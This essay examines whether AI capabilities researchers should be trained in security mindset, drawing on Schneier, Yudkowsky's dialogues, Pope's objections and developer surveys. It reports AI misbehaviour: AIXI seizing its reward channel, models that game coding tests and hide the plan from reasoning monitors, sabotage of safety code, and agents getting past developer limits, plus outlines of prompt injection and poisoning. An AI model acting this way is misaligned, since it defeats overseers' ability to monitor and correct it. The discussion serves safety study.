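# Training AI capabilities researchers in security mindset: the case for it, what has been tried, and the evidence

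## What security mindset is, and who is meant to learn it

Security mindset is the habit of asking how a system could fail, whether through an attack or through a false assumption its builders made. The term comes from computer security. *The security mindset* (Schoenmakers, Greene and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a way of thinking that some security professionals believe gives them an advantage in their work. People who worry about catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence, meaning harm on the scale of mass death or a lasting loss of human control, have borrowed the term. Some of them want to see more of the habit among capabilities researchers, who make AI systems more capable, as well as among safety staff at AI companies. The line between the two groups is blurry. An engineer who builds the simulated environments in which a model trains may not think of the job as safety work,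 but the engineer's choices determine what the model can access and which behaviour earns a reward.

Whether teaching security mindset would lower the risk depends partly on what it consists of, and people who use the term disagree about that.

The best-known account of security mindset is *The Security Mindset*, a 2008 essay by the cryptographer Bruce Schneier. He writes that engineers think about how to make things work, while security people think about how to make them fail. His first example is an ant farm he opened with a friend, which came with no ants, only a card to fill in with an address so the company could mail some. The friend was surprised that ants could be mailed, but Schneier was interested that the company would send live ants to anyone whose address he wrote on the card. His second example is SmartWater, a liquid with a unique identifier that people paint on their valuables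 to prove ownership. He thought it would be a better idea to paint it on someone else's valuables and then call the police. Neither idea requires technical knowledge, but Schneier suspects that this way of thinking is much harder to teach than cryptography or software security. He presents this as speculation, and praises a university course that was trying to teach it.

In the comments under the essay, several readers objected that good engineers study failure all the time. Another reader answered that engineers mostly study unintelligent failure, such as a flood that weakens the soil or a load heavier than the design allows. Unlike a flood, an attacker looks for the weakest point of a building.

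Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), illustrated this difference with numbers in MIRI's 2017 fictional dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*. In his example, a program accepts one kilobyte of input, which allows roughly 10^2400 different inputs, and 10^100 of these make it misbehave. Only about one input in 10^2300 is dangerous, so a billion random inputs a second would not hit one before the end of the universe, but someone who understands the program may be able to work one out. Yudkowsky adds that any process that systematically selects for odd states of a system, whether or not it is malicious, will find states that accident never would. This is why he thinks the lesson carries over to AI.

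### The two halves

Yudkowsky divides security mindset into two parts, and full security mindset requires both. The easier part, ordinary paranoia, is imagining attacks and adding a defence against each. The harder part is designing a system so that its safety rests on few assumptions, and examining each of those assumptions. His main example is a computer that checks passwords.

A naive password system keeps a file that lists each user name with its password. A programmer with ordinary paranoia imagines an intruder reading that file, and moves it to a protected part of the disk behind special code. The system's security now depends on the assumption that nobody can read the file, which may not hold. The special code runs rarely, so it is more likely to contain bugs, and there may be a way to read data from the disk that bypasses the code.

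The programmer's next idea is to encrypt the file. But the computer has to decrypt it whenever someone logs in, so it must hold the key somewhere, and the intruder can steal the key too. The programmer can encrypt that key with another key, hide it in a second place, and continue until there are seven keys in seven places. Even if each theft had a one-in-ten chance of success, seven keys would not cut the intruder's chances to one in ten million, because the thefts are not independent. Someone who has already read the encrypted file and the first key has probably found a way to read the disk directly, and the other keys are on the same disk. Each hiding place also needs more code, which could contain the bug that exposes the disk.

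A designer with the harder skill asks instead how the computer could check passwords without storing them. The answer is a one-way hash, a function that is easy to compute and, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to run backwards. The computer stores only the hash of each password. At login it hashes whatever the user types and compares the result with the stored value. An intruder who reads the whole file finds only password hashes, which can't be typed in to log in, so the design no longer depends on the file being unreadable.

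The designer still restricts access to the file, in case someone finds a way to break the hash. Because some users will choose "password" whatever the rules, the designer also adds a salt, a random value that the computer mixes into each password before hashing. With a separate salt for each account, an intruder has to guess against each account separately and cannot test one prepared list against them all. Yudkowsky concedes that these measures are not complete protection, since an intruder with access to the computer's memory could still pick up a password just after the user enters it.

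The harder half does not always involve an attacker. The MIRI dialogue borrows a case from the blog Freedom to Tinker, about companies that sent automatic emails from invented addresses at donotreply.com, a domain they did not own, and assumed that replies went nowhere. Someone registered the domain and began to receive the replies, including bounced messages that contained bank account statements and information about military sites in Iraq. The companies could have foreseen the danger by thinking hard about what might arrive at such an address. They could also have avoided using a domain they did not own, which works even for people who are not clever enough to foresee the danger.

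The short entry on the term at LessWrong, a discussion forum on rationality and AI, argues that a secure system needs a positive argument for why it is secure, because a team could go on finding and patching flaws forever. This distinction between patching flaws and showing that a system is secure matters for two common tools, threat models and red teams. A threat model is a written account of what people want to protect, from whom or what, and how that protection could fail. In the password example, it would list the accounts, an intruder who can read the disk, and the routes past the file system. Writing a threat model makes people state their assumptions. A red team is a group that an organisation assigns to attack its own system or plan, so that it can repair the flaws they find. Red teams mostly exercise ordinary paranoia, or what education researchers call adversarial thinking, the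 teachable skill of reasoning as an opponent of the system would. A system may still have flaws even if its red team finds none.

Yudkowsky is much more confident about how to train the easier half, for which he points to classes where students work out how to attack everyday systems. For the harder half, he advises writing down, in strictly factual terms, the story on which one's belief in a system's safety rests, then asking whether it includes every empirical assumption and whether one believes them all. "The login system keeps out attackers" would not belong in the story, because it states the hoped-for result and leaves out the facts that would produce it. He calls this advice "screwy" and expects that it will probably not work, which is a problem for anyone planning a course. In the sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, he says an ordinary paranoid might be able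 to secure a very simple internet-connected system by looking up standard practice and using well-checked software. Systems so new that their builders must invent their own practices are harder to secure, and the most capable AI systems look much more like those.

### Three meanings of security for an AI developer

At an AI company, "security" can mean protecting models from theft, protecting AI products from attackers, or building systems that stay safe when the AI itself looks for unintended ways to achieve its goals. A course that teaches one of these may do little for the others.

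Foreign states are among the most likely thieves of a frontier model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Capabilities researchers often work directly with the weights, so they need the familiar workplace training in how to recognise fraudulent messages, handle credentials and devices, and give each account only the access its task requires. Ordinary paranoia covers much of what they need here, because specialists have already written the standard practice.

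Attackers of an AI product manipulate the model's behaviour without stealing its weights. In prompt injection, for instance, an attacker plants text in a document or web page so that a model will treat it as an instruction. Other attackers corrupt the model's training data. A programmer can often fix a flaw in ordinary software by changing some code, but a model that leaks private data may need retraining or new operating instructions, and sometimes its owner can only accept the risk. Practice in attacking models, together with secure programming, is the natural training for defending against these attacks, and general lessons about passwords and phishing contribute little.

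The remaining aim is the one closest to catastrophic risk, and the analogy with computer security fits it least well. *AI safety mindset*, an article on Arbital, a reference site that Yudkowsky helped to build, gives the example of AIXI, computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical design for a general intelligence. AIXI chooses whatever actions maximise the number that arrives through its reward channel. Hutter imagined that its makers would control the channel and use it to train the agent to do as they wished. His student Nick Hay pointed out that AIXI would collect more reward by seizing the channel. The failure would come from the makers' assumption that AIXI could best get reward by earning their approval, not from a malfunction or an outside attack.

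Arbital also offers a logical metaphor for why such problems are hard. An ordinary engineer needs to find one design *d* that works, ∃*d* W(*d*), while a security engineer needs a design that survives every attack *a* within the opponent's reach, ∃*d* ∀*a* S(*d*, *a*). Success against all the attacks so far is only probable evidence for the second claim. With a powerful AI, the attacks become all the ways the system could score well on its objective, including those its makers would hate.

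Unlike an attacker in computer security, an AI is not an adversary at all if its makers get everything right. *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, a LessWrong post, quotes a rule with no strong counterpart in traditional computer security, which is to avoid facing a superhuman adversary in the first place, because humans cannot build security that would stop it from getting what it wants. Yudkowsky's own proposals take the same approach. He would have developers build the AI to suspend itself after a set amount of improvement until a programmer has checked the result, rather than guess how fast it could improve itself overnight and rely on an operator to press a stop button in time. He would also have them build it to use only methods that an operator has approved.

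Training for this purpose would have to give researchers practice in doubting their own designs. According to Arbital, MIRI asks new researchers to write a simple program that would either do something useful or destroy the world if it ran on a computer of unlimited power. Senior colleagues then argue about what the program would do. A premortem, in which a team assumes that its plan has failed and writes down why, is a milder exercise of this kind. Courses in conventional security could help here only through transfer, which means applying a skill in a setting unlike the one where it was learned. Some of what these courses teach does apply directly to AI, such as strict limits on access, which restrain a misbehaving AI agent as well as a thief.

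### Objections to the concept

Some critics within security education doubt that there is a single security mindset to teach, because they find little evidence that one attitude enables a person to think like an attacker. They propose several attitudes instead, each belonging to a security role in the development of a system. In a course based on this proposal, the designer of a training environment would learn to question different things from the person who monitors a model after release, instead of both doing the same exercise in breaking things. Weak evidence for one attitude is not evidence for several, but the proposal has the practical advantage of tying each lesson to decisions people make at work.

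Others accept the concept but dispute Yudkowsky's division of it into two kinds of thinking. One LessWrong commenter, who had recently taken a university class in computer security, saw a continuum instead. Exam scores in the class had a single peak, whereas an ability that people either have or lack might produce two. This is weak evidence, because the class dealt largely with specific technical flaws and general principles, and its exam may not have measured the harder skill. The commenter's experience at work is more informative. At one company an attack succeeded because an engineer had used the standard print function on a web page instead of the version that strips out hostile code. Searching the company's code for the standard function would have caught the error, but nobody had done so. If most organisations fall short even of ordinary paranoia, teaching that easier half could bring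 most of the gain.

Yudkowsky's evidence for two kinds of security thinking is not strong either. He relies on his experience of how people reason, says the division is his own, and grants that real categories are often fuzzy. The disagreement still affects what a course should teach. On his view, many people may never acquire the harder skill, so a company should teach ordinary paranoia widely, along with standard deep ideas such as hashing, and teach people to seek and heed an expert's judgement. On the continuum view, most people should keep improving with practice, and a list of principles with worked examples is sensible course material, though Yudkowsky would class it among the platitudes.

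The AI researcher Quintin Pope raises a more basic objection in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*. He argues that machine learning, like most fields, is unlike computer security, and that people do not bring a security mindset to most of what they do, including raising children. In his view, a system that learns to predict human preferences does not want to predict them, so it is not looking for ways to make its predictions easier. He accepts that a misaligned AI, one with aims contrary to its makers', would be an adversary and would call for security thinking, but he does not think the training process is an adversary. Yudkowsky would presumably reply that selection for odd states is enough to call for security thinking, even without a hostile will. The two therefore disagree about whether training pushes a system towards its designers' blind spots as persistently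 as an attacker would. If Pope is right, capabilities researchers have good reason to learn how to protect weights, products and the limits on an AI agent's access, but much less reason to presume that the next training method will fail.

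## How training could lower catastrophic risk, and where the argument can fail

Nobody seems to have published a proposal devoted to training capabilities researchers in security mindset. The idea appears briefly in proposals that are mainly about something else, such as getting more people into security jobs or improving safety culture across the field. Anyone judging the idea has to piece together the case for it from these proposals, and their authors might not all agree with that case.

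### The neighbouring proposals

Some proposals concern security specialists. Zabel and Muehlhauser (2019), who worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, suggested that people already worried about global catastrophes consider careers in information security. They feared that states would steal the technology of leading AI projects. Theft could put it into the hands of malicious or careless developers first, and could also speed up a race that left too little time for safety research. They made the appeal partly because Open Philanthropy had been looking without success since February 2018 for a full-time security expert to help the organisations it funded. They estimated that demand was then roughly 3 to 15 such people, thought it more likely than not that demand would exceed 25 in ten years, and considered a figure above 75 plausible. They mention security mindset only as a trait candidates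 should have, and as something some researchers consider important for alignment research, the attempt to give AI systems the aims their makers intend.

Ladish and Heim, in *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* (2022), also wrote mainly about theft, but they said more about alignment. In one example, a developer suspects that a code-writing model might be a security threat, and decides that it is enough to run the model in a Docker container, a common way of separating a program from the rest of a computer. In another, tools that inspect a model's internal state keep showing that the model says things it represents as false, so the developers use the tools' output to train the falsehoods away. Ladish and Heim think that both developers have failed to apply the security mindset. They do not explain why, but the problem with the second plan is presumably that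 the model may learn to fool the tools instead of learning to be honest. They call the mindset "hard to learn and harder to teach", and hope that more contact between security people and alignment researchers would help more AI researchers build it, but they do not describe a course.

Where people do offer training, it often teaches security staff about AI rather than teaching AI researchers about security. *How do we convince more cybersecurity professionals to care* describes a course that teaches companies' security teams to build machine learning models, so that they can see where the weaknesses of AI products come from. *The AI infrastructure security shortlist* expresses a funder's interest in training security engineers in AI risk. One practical reason is that security professionals can learn what they need to know about AI much more easily than newcomers can become skilled in security,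 according to *AI security*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. That is a good reason to fill security jobs with security people, but a weaker argument against teaching capabilities researchers a habit for use in their existing work, since nobody expects them to become specialists.

Supporters of another plan want to persuade as many capabilities researchers as possible to move into safety research, through individual conversations, mentoring and social prestige, until someone solves the alignment problem. Critics answered that more than 10,000 people had attended a single machine learning conference in 2019, that several prominent researchers had already spent many hours on the arguments without changing their minds, and that safety research could not absorb many newcomers. One supporter replied that fewer than a thousand people push general capabilities forward.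 Security mindset training asks less of researchers, who can learn to question a design without accepting a forecast of doom or leaving a well-paid job. But it does not enlarge the much smaller field of safety research, which is the plan's main benefit.

The closest thing to a dedicated proposal is *Security Mindset* (elspood, 2022), written by a security professional who had attacked and defended computer systems for a living since 2000. elspood wants people to cultivate the mindset in as many machine learning research teams as possible. Software teams often describe a new feature through a "user story", a sentence or two about something a user wants to do. elspood used to ask for at least three "abuser stories" to go with each one, such as someone ordering 2^64 + 1 items, or paying minus $100 and then asking for a refund. Most engineers did not take to this way of thinking, but elspood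 found that having one or two security "champions" in a team greatly improved its chances.

If that experience carries over to AI, a company could train a few promising people in each team rather than everyone. But elspood also reports that leaders' support for security work, above all through incentives, was the best predictor of an organisation's rate of security defects. One company threatened to fire any developer who marked a security defect as closed without fixing it. Leaders who care about security probably also let champions flourish, so the champions may deserve less credit than they seem to. All of this is one practitioner's recollection, without published figures.

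elspood has another lesson that counts against relying on training. After years of work on how to eliminate whole classes of flaw in web applications, elspood found a scalable solution for roughly 80% of them, and the solution was usually to make the mistake impossible. One notorious class, for example, disappeared from web applications when developers lost direct control over the computer's memory. Where a company can remove an opportunity for error like this, it should do so before it teaches anyone to be careful. elspood doubts that such restrictions would suit most research, which is where trained judgement would have to do more of the work.

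A broader proposal concerns safety culture, the attitudes and beliefs about safety among the people who create a system. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) ask researchers to look beyond individual faults to the conditions that let faults cause harm, including incentives, pressure to produce, the resources of safety teams and the judgement of leaders. They quote the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's view that culture is the most important thing to fix to prevent future accidents. They also cite a 1984 report for the US Department of Defense, which estimated that about 75% of safety-critical decisions are made early in a system's development. If AI is similar, capabilities researchers make many of the important decisions, and a safety team that first sees a finished model is too late to influence them. This is probably the best argument for training capabilities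 researchers in particular, though an old report on aircraft procurement is weak evidence for a figure about AI.

Hendrycks and Mazeika do not draw that conclusion. They recommend that capabilities researchers concentrate on the benefits of AI and safety researchers on unlikely disasters, with the two groups working together as security engineers and other software engineers do. Anyone who favours training must therefore believe that this division of labour leaves a gap, because safety researchers may never see an assumption that capabilities researchers made without noticing.

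### From a lesson to a safer system

Suppose a capabilities researcher takes a course in security mindset and later works on a design that could fail catastrophically. The course can prevent the failure only if the researcher learned the skill, retained it, and uses it without being asked for a security review. The danger must also be of a kind that such thinking reveals, and whoever controls the design must heed the warning.

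Some invented values give a feel for how quickly these conditions add up. Say there is a 0.4 chance that the researcher learns the skill and keeps it, a 0.5 chance that someone who has kept it uses it unprompted, a 0.3 chance that those in charge heed the result, and a 0.5 chance that the danger is of the right kind. Then

0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.03.

Each value is conditional on the earlier conditions holding, so the values can be multiplied even if the conditions are not independent. Nobody has measured any of them, and 3% is an illustration rather than an estimate. Still, the example shows course designers that how managers respond to warnings can matter more than the quality of the course. If a perfect course raised the first value from 0.4 to 1, the product would rise only to 0.075. If managers always heeded a warning, with the course unchanged, the product would be 0.10.

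Training many people makes it more likely that someone will catch the problem, but it helps only with the conditions that vary from person to person. Suppose twenty researchers work on the design, and each independently has a 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 chance of keeping the skill and using it. The chance that at least one of them raises the alarm is 1 − 0.8^20, or about 99%. But if a single manager decides whether to heed warnings, and the danger is either a kind that the training teaches everyone to spot or a kind that it teaches no one to spot, the overall chance of success is about 0.99 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 15%. Training more people hardly changes that.

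A 15% or even a 3% chance of preventing a catastrophe would easily justify a short course. The real chance would be lower, because a red team or an untrained colleague would sometimes have noticed the flaw anyway, and because most researchers will never work on a design whose flaws could cause a catastrophe.

Whether the training has a lasting effect also depends on the workplace. People in computer security keep up the habit of looking for flaws because attackers regularly exploit the ones they miss. A machine learning researcher whose employer rewards higher benchmark scores gets no such reminder, and may well stop using the skill even if they understood it during the course. The habit would last longer if it helped with everyday problems, such as working out why a training run had produced a model that scored well but worked badly.

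The same difference makes it harder for AI researchers to get their warnings taken seriously. Browser developers fix some kinds of crash without waiting for proof of an attack, because many earlier crashes of the same kind turned out to be exploitable. An AI researcher who objects that a training method might produce deceptive behaviour has no comparable record to cite, so even a correct objection may look like speculation to a manager with a release date.

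As for the last condition, training researchers to find false assumptions is well suited to some dangers but nearly useless against others. Hendrycks and Mazeika list hazards that include AI systems gaming a faulty objective, developing unexpected abilities, or deceiving their makers. A researcher might prevent some of these by examining a design. Their list also includes the use of AI in weapons, the entrenchment of a powerful group's values, and a gradual loss of human competence as people hand over more decisions to machines. These could happen even if AI systems work exactly as their developers intended.

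### Yudkowsky's odds

Yudkowsky argues that small improvements of this sort are worthless to a project that starts in a bad enough position. In *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, an investor asks a security expert to give a few tips to Mr Topaz, who is building drones that buy and sell goods. When the investor had suggested that someone might trick the drones into handing out money, Mr Topaz had replied that of course his company would not program them to give money to just anyone. The expert concludes that he lacks even ordinary paranoia and that she cannot help.

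She rejects the compromise of a special adviser. An adviser has limited influence and would use up some of it every time they wanted the company to leave out a convenient but risky feature. Whoever is in charge would try to bargain the adviser down, as if the danger were negotiable. For a new secure operating system, she would want three experienced, full-time security professionals with high authority, one of them a co-founder.

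Hiring is also a problem, because people who lack security mindset struggle to recognise it in others and may choose someone who merely talks impressively about risk. As evidence, Yudkowsky cites the many websites that require capital letters, numbers and punctuation in passwords. He thinks customers and investors take such rules as a sign of care, while people who know the subject see that the company never consulted a real expert.

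His calculation uses odds instead of percentages. If the chance of success is p, the odds in its favour are p / (1 − p). Yudkowsky suggests that effort multiplies these odds, so an improvement by a factor of k turns a chance of p into

kp / (1 − p + kp).

He puts the odds against Mr Topaz at 1,000,000:1. If careful diplomacy and a few tips improve those odds fivefold, they become 200,000:1 against, and the chance of success rises from about 0.0001% to 0.0005%. A project with a 15% chance of success has odds of 15:85 in favour. The same fivefold improvement makes them 75:85 and raises the chance to about 47%, a gain roughly 80,000 times as large.

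| Starting chance of success | Chance after a fivefold gain in odds | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 0.0005% | 0.0004 |
| 15% | 47% | 32 |
| 31% | 69% | 38 |
| 95% | 99% | 4 |

A fivefold improvement in a project's odds of success adds the most percentage points when the project starts with about a 31% chance. A safer project gains fewer percentage points, but the improvement is still valuable because going from 95% to 99% removes about four fifths of the remaining risk.

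The mathematics is sound, so the argument depends on its inputs. Yudkowsky made up the million-to-one odds for Mr Topaz, a fictional executive he designed to be hopeless. People who have studied the risk give very different answers about whether any real AI company resembles Mr Topaz. Hendrycks and Mazeika noted in 2022 that some estimates of existential risk from AI over the next century were in the single digits. Those estimates are for the whole world rather than a single project, but they belong near the bottom of the table.

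Someone who cannot tell which row is right should average over them. Suppose a funder thinks it 90% likely that a company is as hopeless as Mr Topaz's and 10% likely that it has a 15% chance of success. The expected gain from a fivefold improvement is about 3.2 percentage points, nearly all of it from the less likely case. Yudkowsky warns against assuming that a situation is hopeful because one could achieve nothing otherwise. The funder avoids this mistake by giving the hopeless case its full 90% weight, even though it contributes almost nothing to the decision.

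Training also might not multiply the odds by the same factor everywhere. A course might improve them a great deal at a company whose leaders want to hear criticism, but do nothing at one whose leaders resent it. That would make Yudkowsky right about Mr Topaz for a simpler reason, and would strengthen the case for choosing trainees by where they work.

Partial success can also be useful. In 80,000 Hours' *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI* (2025), Holden Karnofsky argues that security which a state could eventually defeat may still delay its theft of a model by months, and that a few months could matter a great deal once AI systems are very powerful. A partial defence is less useful when the first failure is irreversible.

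Training capabilities researchers in security mindset partly avoids the problem of advisers who lack the power to act on their own advice. A researcher who designs a training environment has the authority to apply that skill to the design, without having to persuade someone else. Executives still make larger decisions, such as whether to delay a release, and the researcher has little more influence over those than an adviser does.

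This reply works only if insiders can acquire the skill, and Yudkowsky's expert mocks the idea of turning Mr Topaz into Bruce Schneier by talking to him. A commenter on *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* offered a counterexample from a large maker of medical equipment, which had put one of its own development managers in charge of security. The company let him hire consultants and sent him to training courses and hacker conferences. The commenter thought the conferences were crucial. After some years the manager could judge the consultants' work and recruit real professionals. At another large company the same approach also produced competent people, but they grew tired of having little influence and left for security jobs elsewhere. These are two anecdotes from one person. They suggest that loyal insiders can learn a lot through years of immersion, which is far more than a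 short course provides, and that a company can lose the benefit by ignoring them.

Listening to such people would also slow development. The expert in the dialogue estimates that building a robust version of a new system takes an extra two years or 50% more development time, whichever is less, and calls this a very optimistic lower bound. She adds that any method that makes careful work faster can make careless work faster still. Unless competitors accept similar delays, through regulation or agreement, a company that trains its researchers and acts on what they find may therefore fall behind one that does neither, and the less cautious company's design may decide the outcome.

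### Does the security analogy fit?

The argument for training assumes that AI development contains dangers of the kind that security mindset reveals. Quintin Pope objects to the analogy with computer security. A defence that stops 99% of new attacks on a computer will soon stop almost none, because attackers learn to avoid it. But he argues that a training method that gives an AI acceptable values 99% of the time is very close to a complete solution, because the training algorithm does not adapt to defeat the method.

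Pope also gives examples of machine learning behaving differently from the systems that security engineers protect. Researchers can swap neighbouring layers of some models and lose little performance, whereas swapping two steps of an encryption scheme usually ruins it. They can also double the size of a model or its training data without adjusting much else, and the larger model is often more robust. Pope therefore distrusts intuitions from any other field. But he accepts that users may attack a finished model, and that ordinary security thinking applies to them.

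Critics reply that he is looking for the adversary in the wrong place. Developers choose what counts as a good score in training, and if they choose badly, they may get a capable system with the wrong aims that works against them. On this view, researchers need security mindset when they select the objective and the data, before there is an adversary, to avoid creating one. Critics would like researchers to ask of every alignment method whether it will still work once the system can think about it.

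Pope and his critics agree that the aim is to avoid producing a hostile system, not to withstand one. They disagree mainly about how easily one could arise by accident. Pope thinks most reasonable training will produce decent values, while his critics think decent values are a small target.

Whether 99% is reassuring depends on how often developers run the risk. If a hundred training runs each had an independent 1% chance of producing a catastrophically misaligned system, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Real failures would not be independent, since laboratories use similar methods, so the true figure could be much lower. Hendrycks and Mazeika measure reliability in "nines", defined for a success probability p as −log10(1 − p), so that 90% is one nine and 99% is two. Each extra nine cuts the chance of failure tenfold. They argue that no level of existential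 risk is low enough to stop reducing it, because people could not recover from even one such catastrophe. Reaching Pope's 99% would be a remarkable achievement, but there would still be good reason to look for the remaining 1%.

Others complain that the whole debate relies too little on evidence. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) say they expected Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to be full of evidence for the claim in its title, but that it was not. One place to look for evidence is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend.

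In 2025 OpenAI researchers reported on a model that cheated on programming tasks during training by making the tests pass without solving the problem. It often stated this plan in its written reasoning. When the researchers penalised it for such statements, it learned to stop making them and went on cheating. This is close to the mistake that Ladish and Heim had warned about three years earlier. Pope's critics can fairly say that a way of detecting bad behaviour stopped working once training penalised the statements it relied on, even though nobody had hostile intent. Pope could fairly answer that the learning algorithm had not changed, and that the researchers had in effect rewarded the model for not stating its plans.

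Anthropic researchers found in the same year that a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to misbehave in other ways, including sabotaging code meant for safety research. This supports the fear that a small error in the objective can have much wider effects. But they also found that most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared if they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. The success of such a simple remedy fits Pope's view better than the view that every fix leads to a cleverer kind of failure.

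These experiments are good evidence that designers overlook ways to score well, and that training finds them. They are weaker evidence about catastrophe, since the researchers noticed the behaviour and could study it, though in some of the 2026 laboratory incidents, AI agents got past limits that their developers had relied on. Some researchers expect that visible, survivable failures will keep coming first and will teach developers what to look for. elspood expects the opposite, because web developers needed many examples before they understood how to prevent one common type of attack properly, and AI developers may not get several chances at each type of failure. A course would mainly save time if the first view is right, because capabilities researchers would pick up much of the skill from experience, but if elspood is right, they will have to practise on failures that nobody has yet seen.

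### How training could backfire

Training researchers in security mindset could make AI systems more capable. Suppose a researcher notices that a model can earn reward in a training environment by passing tests without writing working code. Fixing the environment removes an opportunity for reward hacking, and it also makes the model a better programmer. Hendrycks and Mazeika call such side effects capabilities externalities. Their example is the use of human preferences to train language models, which some people regard as safety work. Users prefer more intelligent models, so this training can make models more capable in general. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) calls this a "relative progress problem", because some efforts to make AI safe may advance capabilities more than they advance safeguards.

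Programmes that recruit newcomers to AI safety risk some of them ending up in capabilities work. Training capabilities researchers in security mindset carries a different risk, that they will become better at the jobs they already have. How serious this is depends on what they do with the flaws they find. If they fix only the flaws that hold back performance, the course has in effect taught them debugging. If they also report flaws that do no commercial harm and accept the resulting delays, the course may slow development.

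Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest that safety researchers measure a new method's effect on general capabilities as well as on safety. They demonstrate this with anomaly detection, the task of recognising inputs unlike those a model was trained on. More accurate models tend to be better at it, but some methods improve it without increasing general accuracy. An organisation that runs a course could make a similar comparison by recording which flaws its graduates find and whether the repairs make the models more capable, safer or both.

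People can also misuse what they learn. Practice in attacking models teaches methods that work equally well for thieves and saboteurs. Zabel and Muehlhauser describe a similar difficulty in research on biological weapons, where recording weaknesses in existing defences in order to repair them may inform an attacker. They were also particularly cautious about hiring a security expert who would have access to sensitive information and know the vulnerabilities of the systems that held it. Capabilities researchers may already have such access, so a good course would make a malicious one more dangerous. The added risk is probably small if the course uses methods that are already public, as security bootcamps do, and the company limits each employee's access. Detailed exercises on a company's own unrepaired flaws would need more care.

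False reassurance seems more likely than misuse, because it requires no bad intentions. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* warns that some alignment efforts could persuade people that the risks from AI are low, so that they skip precautions they would otherwise have taken. A company could announce that all its researchers had completed security training, and regulators or investors might accept this as a sign of safety even if the training did little. Researchers could also mislead themselves, since someone who has learned only ordinary paranoia may feel much safer without being so. A little training could also have the opposite effect, leaving people suspicious of everything and unable to help anyone.

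In an interview collected by 80,000 Hours, podcast host Rob Wiblin asked Karnofsky whether better security might merely make people feel safe if a determined state could steal a model anyway. Karnofsky thought not, because if a company had many excellent security people and they all said the model was unsafe, everyone would probably feel less secure than they did in the existing state of confusion. Trained capabilities researchers could have the same effect if they can recognise an unsafe design and are free to say so. A company that counts course certificates and discourages bad news would feel safer without hearing about its unsafe designs.

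## Interviews and surveys: how security experts and AI developers think

A course in security mindset makes sense only if people can learn the mindset and the researchers taking the course lack it. Interviews with security professionals bear on whether it can be learned, and several studies of machine learning developers bear on whether they lack it. Nearly all of those studies, though, are about hostile outsiders rather than the developers' own assumptions.

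### How security professionals describe the mindset

Schoenmakers and colleagues interviewed 21 cybersecurity professionals who strongly identified as having a security mindset. The researchers described the term only minimally, which left interviewees room to explain what it meant to them. They sorted the answers by theme and identified three connected aspects. Monitoring is watching for anything that looks out of place. Investigating is looking into an anomaly until it is clear whether it exposes a flaw. Evaluating is judging how much the flaw matters in its wider context.

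In Schneier's ant farm example, monitoring was noticing that the company would send ants to any address. Investigating would mean finding out whether the company checks who sent the card. Someone evaluating the answer would probably decide that unwanted ants are a nuisance and do nothing more. Popular accounts of the mindset focus on monitoring, but evaluating may matter as much in a workplace, because colleagues will soon stop listening to a researcher who reports every oddity in a training run with equal alarm.

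Schoenmakers and colleagues found that the three aspects, monitoring, investigating and evaluating, develop in different ways. If that is right, one lecture on how to think like an attacker is unlikely to produce all of them. Monitoring seems to be a habit built by repetition, while investigating requires detailed knowledge of a particular system, and evaluating probably takes experience of past failures. The finding also gives some support to critics in security education who doubt that there is a single attitude to teach.

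The interviewees spoke mostly well of the mindset, but they also mentioned pressure on their mental health, tension at work and harm to their personal relationships. Earlier writing on the subject had not mentioned these problems. Interviews with 21 people cannot establish how common they are. The sample may understate them, since people who found the habit unbearable may have left the profession, but security work may also attract anxious people who would have had some of the same problems elsewhere.

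Such interviews cannot show that the mindset can be taught, because the researchers chose people who already believed they had it. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 engineers had a mentor in security and 200 did not, and that 5% of each group has the mindset. Mentors make no difference here, but 40 of the 50 engineers with the mindset had one, so anyone who interviewed only those 50 would conclude that mentors are important. They could discover their mistake only by also talking to engineers who lack the mindset.

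Even if mentors were more common among the experts, that might be because people who already enjoyed finding flaws sought mentors out. A professional who is proud of the mindset may also remember a childhood spent taking things apart and forget the colleague who taught them what to look for, so claims to have been born with it are no better evidence than claims to have learned it. *Security Mindset Fundamentals and Second Language Learning* reports that scholars still disagree about whether the mindset is taught or fostered, and proposes introducing it to schoolchildren through foreign-language lessons. Settling the question would require comparing people who received training with similar people who did not.

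### What machine learning practitioners knew

Most research on developers concerns adversarial machine learning, the study of how attackers can exploit machine learning systems and how to stop them. Attackers can corrupt the training data (poisoning) or alter an input so that the trained model gives a wrong output (evasion). They can also copy a model by sending it many queries, or use its outputs to infer whether a particular person's record was in the training data (membership inference).

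In *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues reported interviews they had carried out for Microsoft at 28 organisations. At each one they spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security. Most of the organisations worked in fields where one would expect unusual care, such as finance, healthcare and cybersecurity. All 28 knew the standard process for building secure software, but only five had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning.

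In these interviews, 22 of 25 organisations lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. Another three, all government organisations, did not answer the question satisfactorily. The paper's introduction gives the best-known figure, 25 out of 28, but the detailed results support the smaller count. The proportion is almost the same either way, at 88% or 89%.

One security analyst told the interviewers that fraudulent emails and malware were the main threats, and that attacks on models looked "futuristic". That ranking may have been sensible in 2020. Another common belief among the analysts, that popular machine learning libraries must already be secure against such attacks, is harder to defend. The interviewers suspected that analysts were used to large companies testing their software thoroughly before release and expected the same here. The analysts presumably had more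 practice in adversarial thinking than most engineers, yet they still made an unexamined assumption about an unfamiliar kind of system. This is weak evidence that security skills may not transfer easily to AI systems, as they would need to for capabilities researchers taking a security course.

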